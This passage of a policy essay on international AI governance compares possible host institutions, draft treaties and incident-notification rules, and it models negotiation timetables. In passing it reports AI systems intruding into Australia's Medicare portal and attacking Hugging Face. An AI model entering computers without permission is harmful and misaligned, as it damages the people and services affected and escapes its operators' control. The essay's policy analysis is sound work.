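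Both the United States and China belong to the United Nations. All 193 member states backed the resolution that created its scientific panel, whose 40 researchers published a first assessment on 1 July 2026 (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). The UN also has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Wilkinson and colleagues think could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. But they doubt that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, and spending cuts have made this worse. The General Assembly can adopt treaties, but usually slowly. It adopted one on cybercrime in December 2024, five years after deciding to have it drafted.

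The OECD could act faster because its council can make decisions that bind its members, as it did for the IEA, but China is not a member. The OECD already has principles on AI and a database of AI incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, uses that database to show incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The database relies on news reports, so some of the increase may only reflect more news coverage of AI.

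| | The Network | United Nations | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States a member? | yes | yes | yes |
| China a member? | no | yes | no |
| Technical staff | strong, but employed by national institutes | a panel of 40 researchers and an office | policy staff and an incident database |
| Whom it can convene | its members and invited experts | every government | its members and invited partners |
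| Binding texts | none | treaties, for states that consent; Security Council decisions, for all | council decisions, for its members |

None of these bodies has everything the IAEA had in 1986. The UN could convene governments while the Network's institutes supplied experts, as long as China could send its own. Finlay has already proposed linking the Network's work with the UN panel's, but the purpose was to agree on how to measure AI systems, not to prepare a treaty. If governments went ahead without China, the OECD would be the simpler choice.

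China has proposed its own host, a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The United States seems unlikely to join a body sponsored by China, given how it has talked about "globalist" regulation.

### A text

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare off-the-shelf agreements. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a group of refrigerant gases called HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough governments were ready to accept it, so negotiators already had a text to work from when that time came.

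Kigali is better evidence that a draft can stay useful for years than that having one speeds up the response to a disaster, since no disaster hurried the governments in 2016. Governments had been discussing versions of the draft since about 2009, both in official talks and in informal ones where they could try out positions without committing themselves. By 2016 they knew fairly well what the others would accept. A draft that one research group has written alone does not give governments this knowledge, however complete it is.

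Wilkinson and colleagues say that for an off-the-shelf agreement to be ready, governments must settle its scope, main duties and wording in advance, and agree in general terms on how to handle compliance. They should build it from modules, so that they can choose the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later, and use existing means of enforcement where possible. Harder questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty to give up, can wait until governments decide whether to bring the agreement into force. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, could host the informal talks.

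The existing drafts fall well short of this. The most detailed is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it. The draft would ban the development of such AI and create a new agency to enforce the ban. It contains these rules:

- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training, unless the agency makes an exception.
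- Developers must report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP beforehand, and the agency can refuse or pause them.
- Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, governments must move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors.
- A council of 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, approves inspections by majority vote.

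The training limit is so strict that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, exceeded it twentyfold, taking about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Governments might accept such a ban after a catastrophe that convinced them their survival was at stake, but probably not after anything less. The drafters call their numbers guesses, leave most annexes unfinished and admit that they are not well versed in international law.

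Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a less severe "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a certain size only with independent audits of the model, the company's security and its management. The Network's institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if they judged from the findings that the risk was unacceptable. The treaty would require much more from the Network than its members have agreed to so far, and it exists as recommendations, not as articles that a government could sign.

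Scholefield and colleagues also reviewed earlier proposals, which suggested thresholds for regulation ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, so even people who want a treaty have not agreed on which models it should cover. Any number would soon need revising, because better methods let developers train the same model with less computing, but drafters could put the threshold in an annex that a committee can change. Deciding what the auditors should look for is harder. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that current tests can't certify a system as safe.

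On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for something closer to the Chernobyl treaties. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

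| | Main duty | Who would oversee it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | no training above a low limit; monitored chips | a new agency | full articles, with unfinished annexes |
| Scholefield and colleagues | audits above a threshold, with possible pauses | the Network's institutes | recommendations |
| Scientists' letter | containment standards and a register of incidents | a new international body | an open letter |

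Governments would find it easiest to agree on the register, but the letter is only a request, so somebody would still have to draft an agreement. They could start from the 1986 notification convention. Most of its articles, on contact points, follow-up information and confidentiality, would need few changes, but the drafters would have to write a new rule for when a country must report.

An official should be able to apply that rule quickly. For example, a government might have three days to notify another country after learning that an AI system developed or run on its territory had entered computers in that country without permission. This would cover an intrusion like the one into Australia's Medicare portal without anyone having to judge how dangerous it was. But the three days would begin only when the government found out, so if no law required the company to tell its own government,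 the government could comply with the agreement without warning anyone.

### Someone who can see the records

A notification agreement can work with only a few facts, but somebody must be able to get them. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems do and how they fail. Regulators largely rely on what developers report or on access companies give voluntarily, and they can't demand all of a company's training data or test results.

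The European Union has gone further than most. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and lets the European Commission demand documents from them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.az. That may be too confident, because the Act mainly applies to models that companies put on the European market, and the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI used only internally.

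Companies have also promised to let outside evaluators see how they operate. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure this access produces useful results. A company can also withdraw access when an incident becomes embarrassing.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments pass emergency powers beforehand. Defined triggers would activate these powers, and officials could then quickly obtain data and temporarily restrict a system's operation, subject to court review. They suggest the Network or the UN panel for the later inquiry into what went wrong. Either would make the inquiry more international, but neither can compel a company to open its records.

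Aviation offers a model for letting foreign governments take part in an investigation that relies on one country's legal powers. Under the rules of the UN's aviation agency, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built it may each send a representative. An AI agreement could instead have the country where the company keeps its records lead, because its courts can enforce a demand for them, and give the countries harmed a right to take part. Under such an agreement, Australian officials could have questioned OpenAI through American investigators after the intrusion into Medicare.

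This arrangement assumes that the company's home country wants to find out what happened. If the country preferred to protect the company, a foreign representative could at least report that investigators had not asked for certain records. The right to report this is weaker than a power to search, but governments are much more likely to accept it.

### Everyone, or a few countries first

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) argues that an International Artificial Intelligence Agency should start with a few members. Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall both worked with the UN's earlier advisory body on AI. Their proposed agency would support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build expertise and give them a trusted forum for sharing information about risks. It would not license every model. A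 coalition of willing countries, scientific institutions and companies could begin the work, with members such as Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. The United States and China would eventually be indispensable, but the agency could start without them.

Belfield would also begin with a limited, but different, group. His agency would grow out of co-operation among American allies in the Network. It could later use access to advanced chips as an incentive, since countries could import them only if they had an approved system of regulation. This might bring in reluctant countries, but it might also make the agency look like a way for those who already have the technology to keep it to themselves. Belfield says such institutions may take "years or decades" to build.

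The World Internet Conference report calls instead for a framework centred on the UN, with all countries represented. Hall is listed among its contributors, so supporters of a coalition and supporters of the UN overlap. She and Chesterman see a coalition as a way to begin, but also argue that the UN must be "part of the answer".

The better choice depends on what members are supposed to contribute. The IEA could be founded without France because the other members had enough oil to share. Members of a notification agreement would contribute information about what companies in their territory have done, and the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. If twenty countries without a major developer signed such an agreement, they would have very little to report.

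A coalition could partly avoid this problem by putting the duty on companies. If its members made up a large enough market, they could require any company that sells AI services there to report incidents directly to them. OpenAI would then have to tell the Australian government about an intrusion whether or not the United States had joined. Companies might threaten to withdraw their products, and smaller countries would have trouble resisting that threat alone. But the United States could also start by joining a small group. The 1986 notification convention, for example, needed only three members to enter into force. The agreement would do some good if the United States were a member, and much more if China also joined.

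### An illustrative timetable

The timetable below is an illustration, not a forecast, of how much time preparation might save. It applies the approximate intervals from two earlier cases to a narrow agreement on notifying other countries of AI incidents. It assumes that negotiators would match the pace of 1986 if a host and a draft were ready, and the pace of 1973–74 if neither was. In 1973–74, the IEA's founders had to settle where to put the agency as well as what it would do.

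| Step | Host and draft ready (1986) | Neither ready (1973–74) |
|---|---|---|
| From the incident to a decision to negotiate | 4 weeks | 17 weeks |
| From that decision to the first working meeting | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Negotiating the text | 5 weeks | 37 weeks, including the choice of host |
| From the finished draft to adoption | 6 weeks | included above |
| **Incident to agreement** | **22 weeks** | **57 weeks** |
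| From agreement to the start of work | 4 to 5 weeks | none, with provisional application |

If the incident happened on 1 March, governments would adopt the agreement in early August if they already had a host and a draft, and in early April of the following year if they didn't.

In the unprepared case, negotiating the text and choosing a host takes nearly two-thirds of the total time. In the prepared case, the longest step is the seven-week wait before the experts meet. A host could shorten this wait by naming the negotiators in advance and having them meet once a year. If they could start within a week of the decision, the agreement would be ready in 16 weeks.

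The comparison probably overstates the benefit of preparation in one respect, because the IEA's founders negotiated about sharing oil, which is much harder than agreeing to send warnings. If an AI text took half as long to negotiate as theirs, governments would reach agreement in about 39 weeks, still four months later than with a host and a draft. But the comparison may also understate the benefit, because negotiators without even the OECD's earlier oil-sharing scheme to build on might have needed longer than 57 weeks.

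Establishing the facts might add little delay to this kind of agreement. The Spanish government took 50 days to explain the blackout of April 2025. If governments waited that long before deciding to negotiate, they would fall about three weeks behind the prepared timetable, and they could recover some of that time by assembling the negotiators while they waited. A dispute over the cause, like the one over the origin of Covid-19, could prevent an agreement if it left governments unwilling to negotiate.

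The table leaves out ratification by individual countries. In the prepared case, work starts when the agreement binds its first three members, which may not include any country with a large AI company. If the United States or China insisted on ratifying the agreement first, ratification could take longer than all the other steps together, so a draft should let countries consent by signature or apply the agreement provisionally.

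### Whether to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for a crisis because they think a serious agreement before one is nearly impossible. They cite the rivalry between the United States and China, and the middle powers' lack of interest in strict rules, which they attribute to fear of losing access to the technology. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and don't welcome a disaster.

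Chesterman and Hall published their article on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. They argue that it is almost always cheaper to build guardrails before a disaster than to repair the damage afterwards. They write that if governments wait for the first AI crisis before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed".

Chesterman's other writing gives the Chatham House side some support. In his review essay, he writes that when governments discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, "there was no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. This fits his view that major institutional change needs a crisis, though he mentions the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action. He can believe that governments usually wait for a disaster and still urge them not to, but that belief makes his and Hall's proposal look less likely to succeed.

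They answer that a coalition does not need everyone's permission. By December 2026 no group of governments had tried to form one, even after that summer's incidents. This somewhat supports Wilkinson and colleagues, although five months is a short time and nobody has tested whether a coalition would work.

The two sides would begin with much the same tasks, since both want to build on the Network and get governments talking about common rules now. They disagree about whether to put political effort into founding a body before a disaster. The history in this field supports Chesterman and Hall on this point more than Wilkinson and colleagues allow. The IAEA was 29 years old when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and governments used it because it already existed. Even a weak agency founded in 2027 might be more useful after a later disaster than an excellent draft with no agency to host it.

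A crisis may also make governments less willing to co-operate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the Baruch Plan. The plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have given an international organization control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and all dangerous nuclear activities. In the shock that followed the first atomic bombs, governments seriously discussed an idea they would normally have dismissed. The plan then failed because of growing rivalry, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

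A government whose companies had caused a disaster with AI systems might likewise classify the evidence, and its rivals might conclude that they needed such systems themselves. There are already small signs of secrecy. According to Chesterman, the US government arranged in 2026 to examine advanced models before their release, but companies take part voluntarily and the benchmarking process is classified.

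Wilkinson and colleagues accept that rushed rules may be bad and will be imposed on countries left out of the talks. They see this as another reason to prepare, since governments can negotiate a draft more carefully when nobody is panicking. Preparation is a good answer to bad drafting but a weaker one to rivalry between countries. The Baruch Plan drew on a detailed American government report, but the Soviet Union still rejected its terms as unfair. A prepared text would have a better chance of being accepted if Chinese experts had helped write it, as Soviet experts did with the guidelines behind the notification convention.

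Some critics reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Their objections, as Hatz summarizes them, are that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Chesterman emphasizes the last objection most. He notes that in the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to bringing their own digital laws into line with human rights, but only "called on" technology companies to respect those rights. A treaty among governments might not reach the people who decide what to build and when to release it.

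Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Belfield goes further, arguing that AI is in one way easier to control than nuclear technology. Each of the specialized goods on the nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. His argument assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous numbers of chips in one place. He concedes that it would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or could spread training over many sites.

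Private ownership is also less of an obstacle to a duty to warn than to a limit on development. Private companies ran most American nuclear plants in 1986, but the United States could still sign the notification convention because American law already required those companies to report accidents to a federal regulator. The treaty only had to require the government to pass the warning on. For AI, most governments would also have to create the domestic reporting duty, which they could do without a treaty or a crisis.
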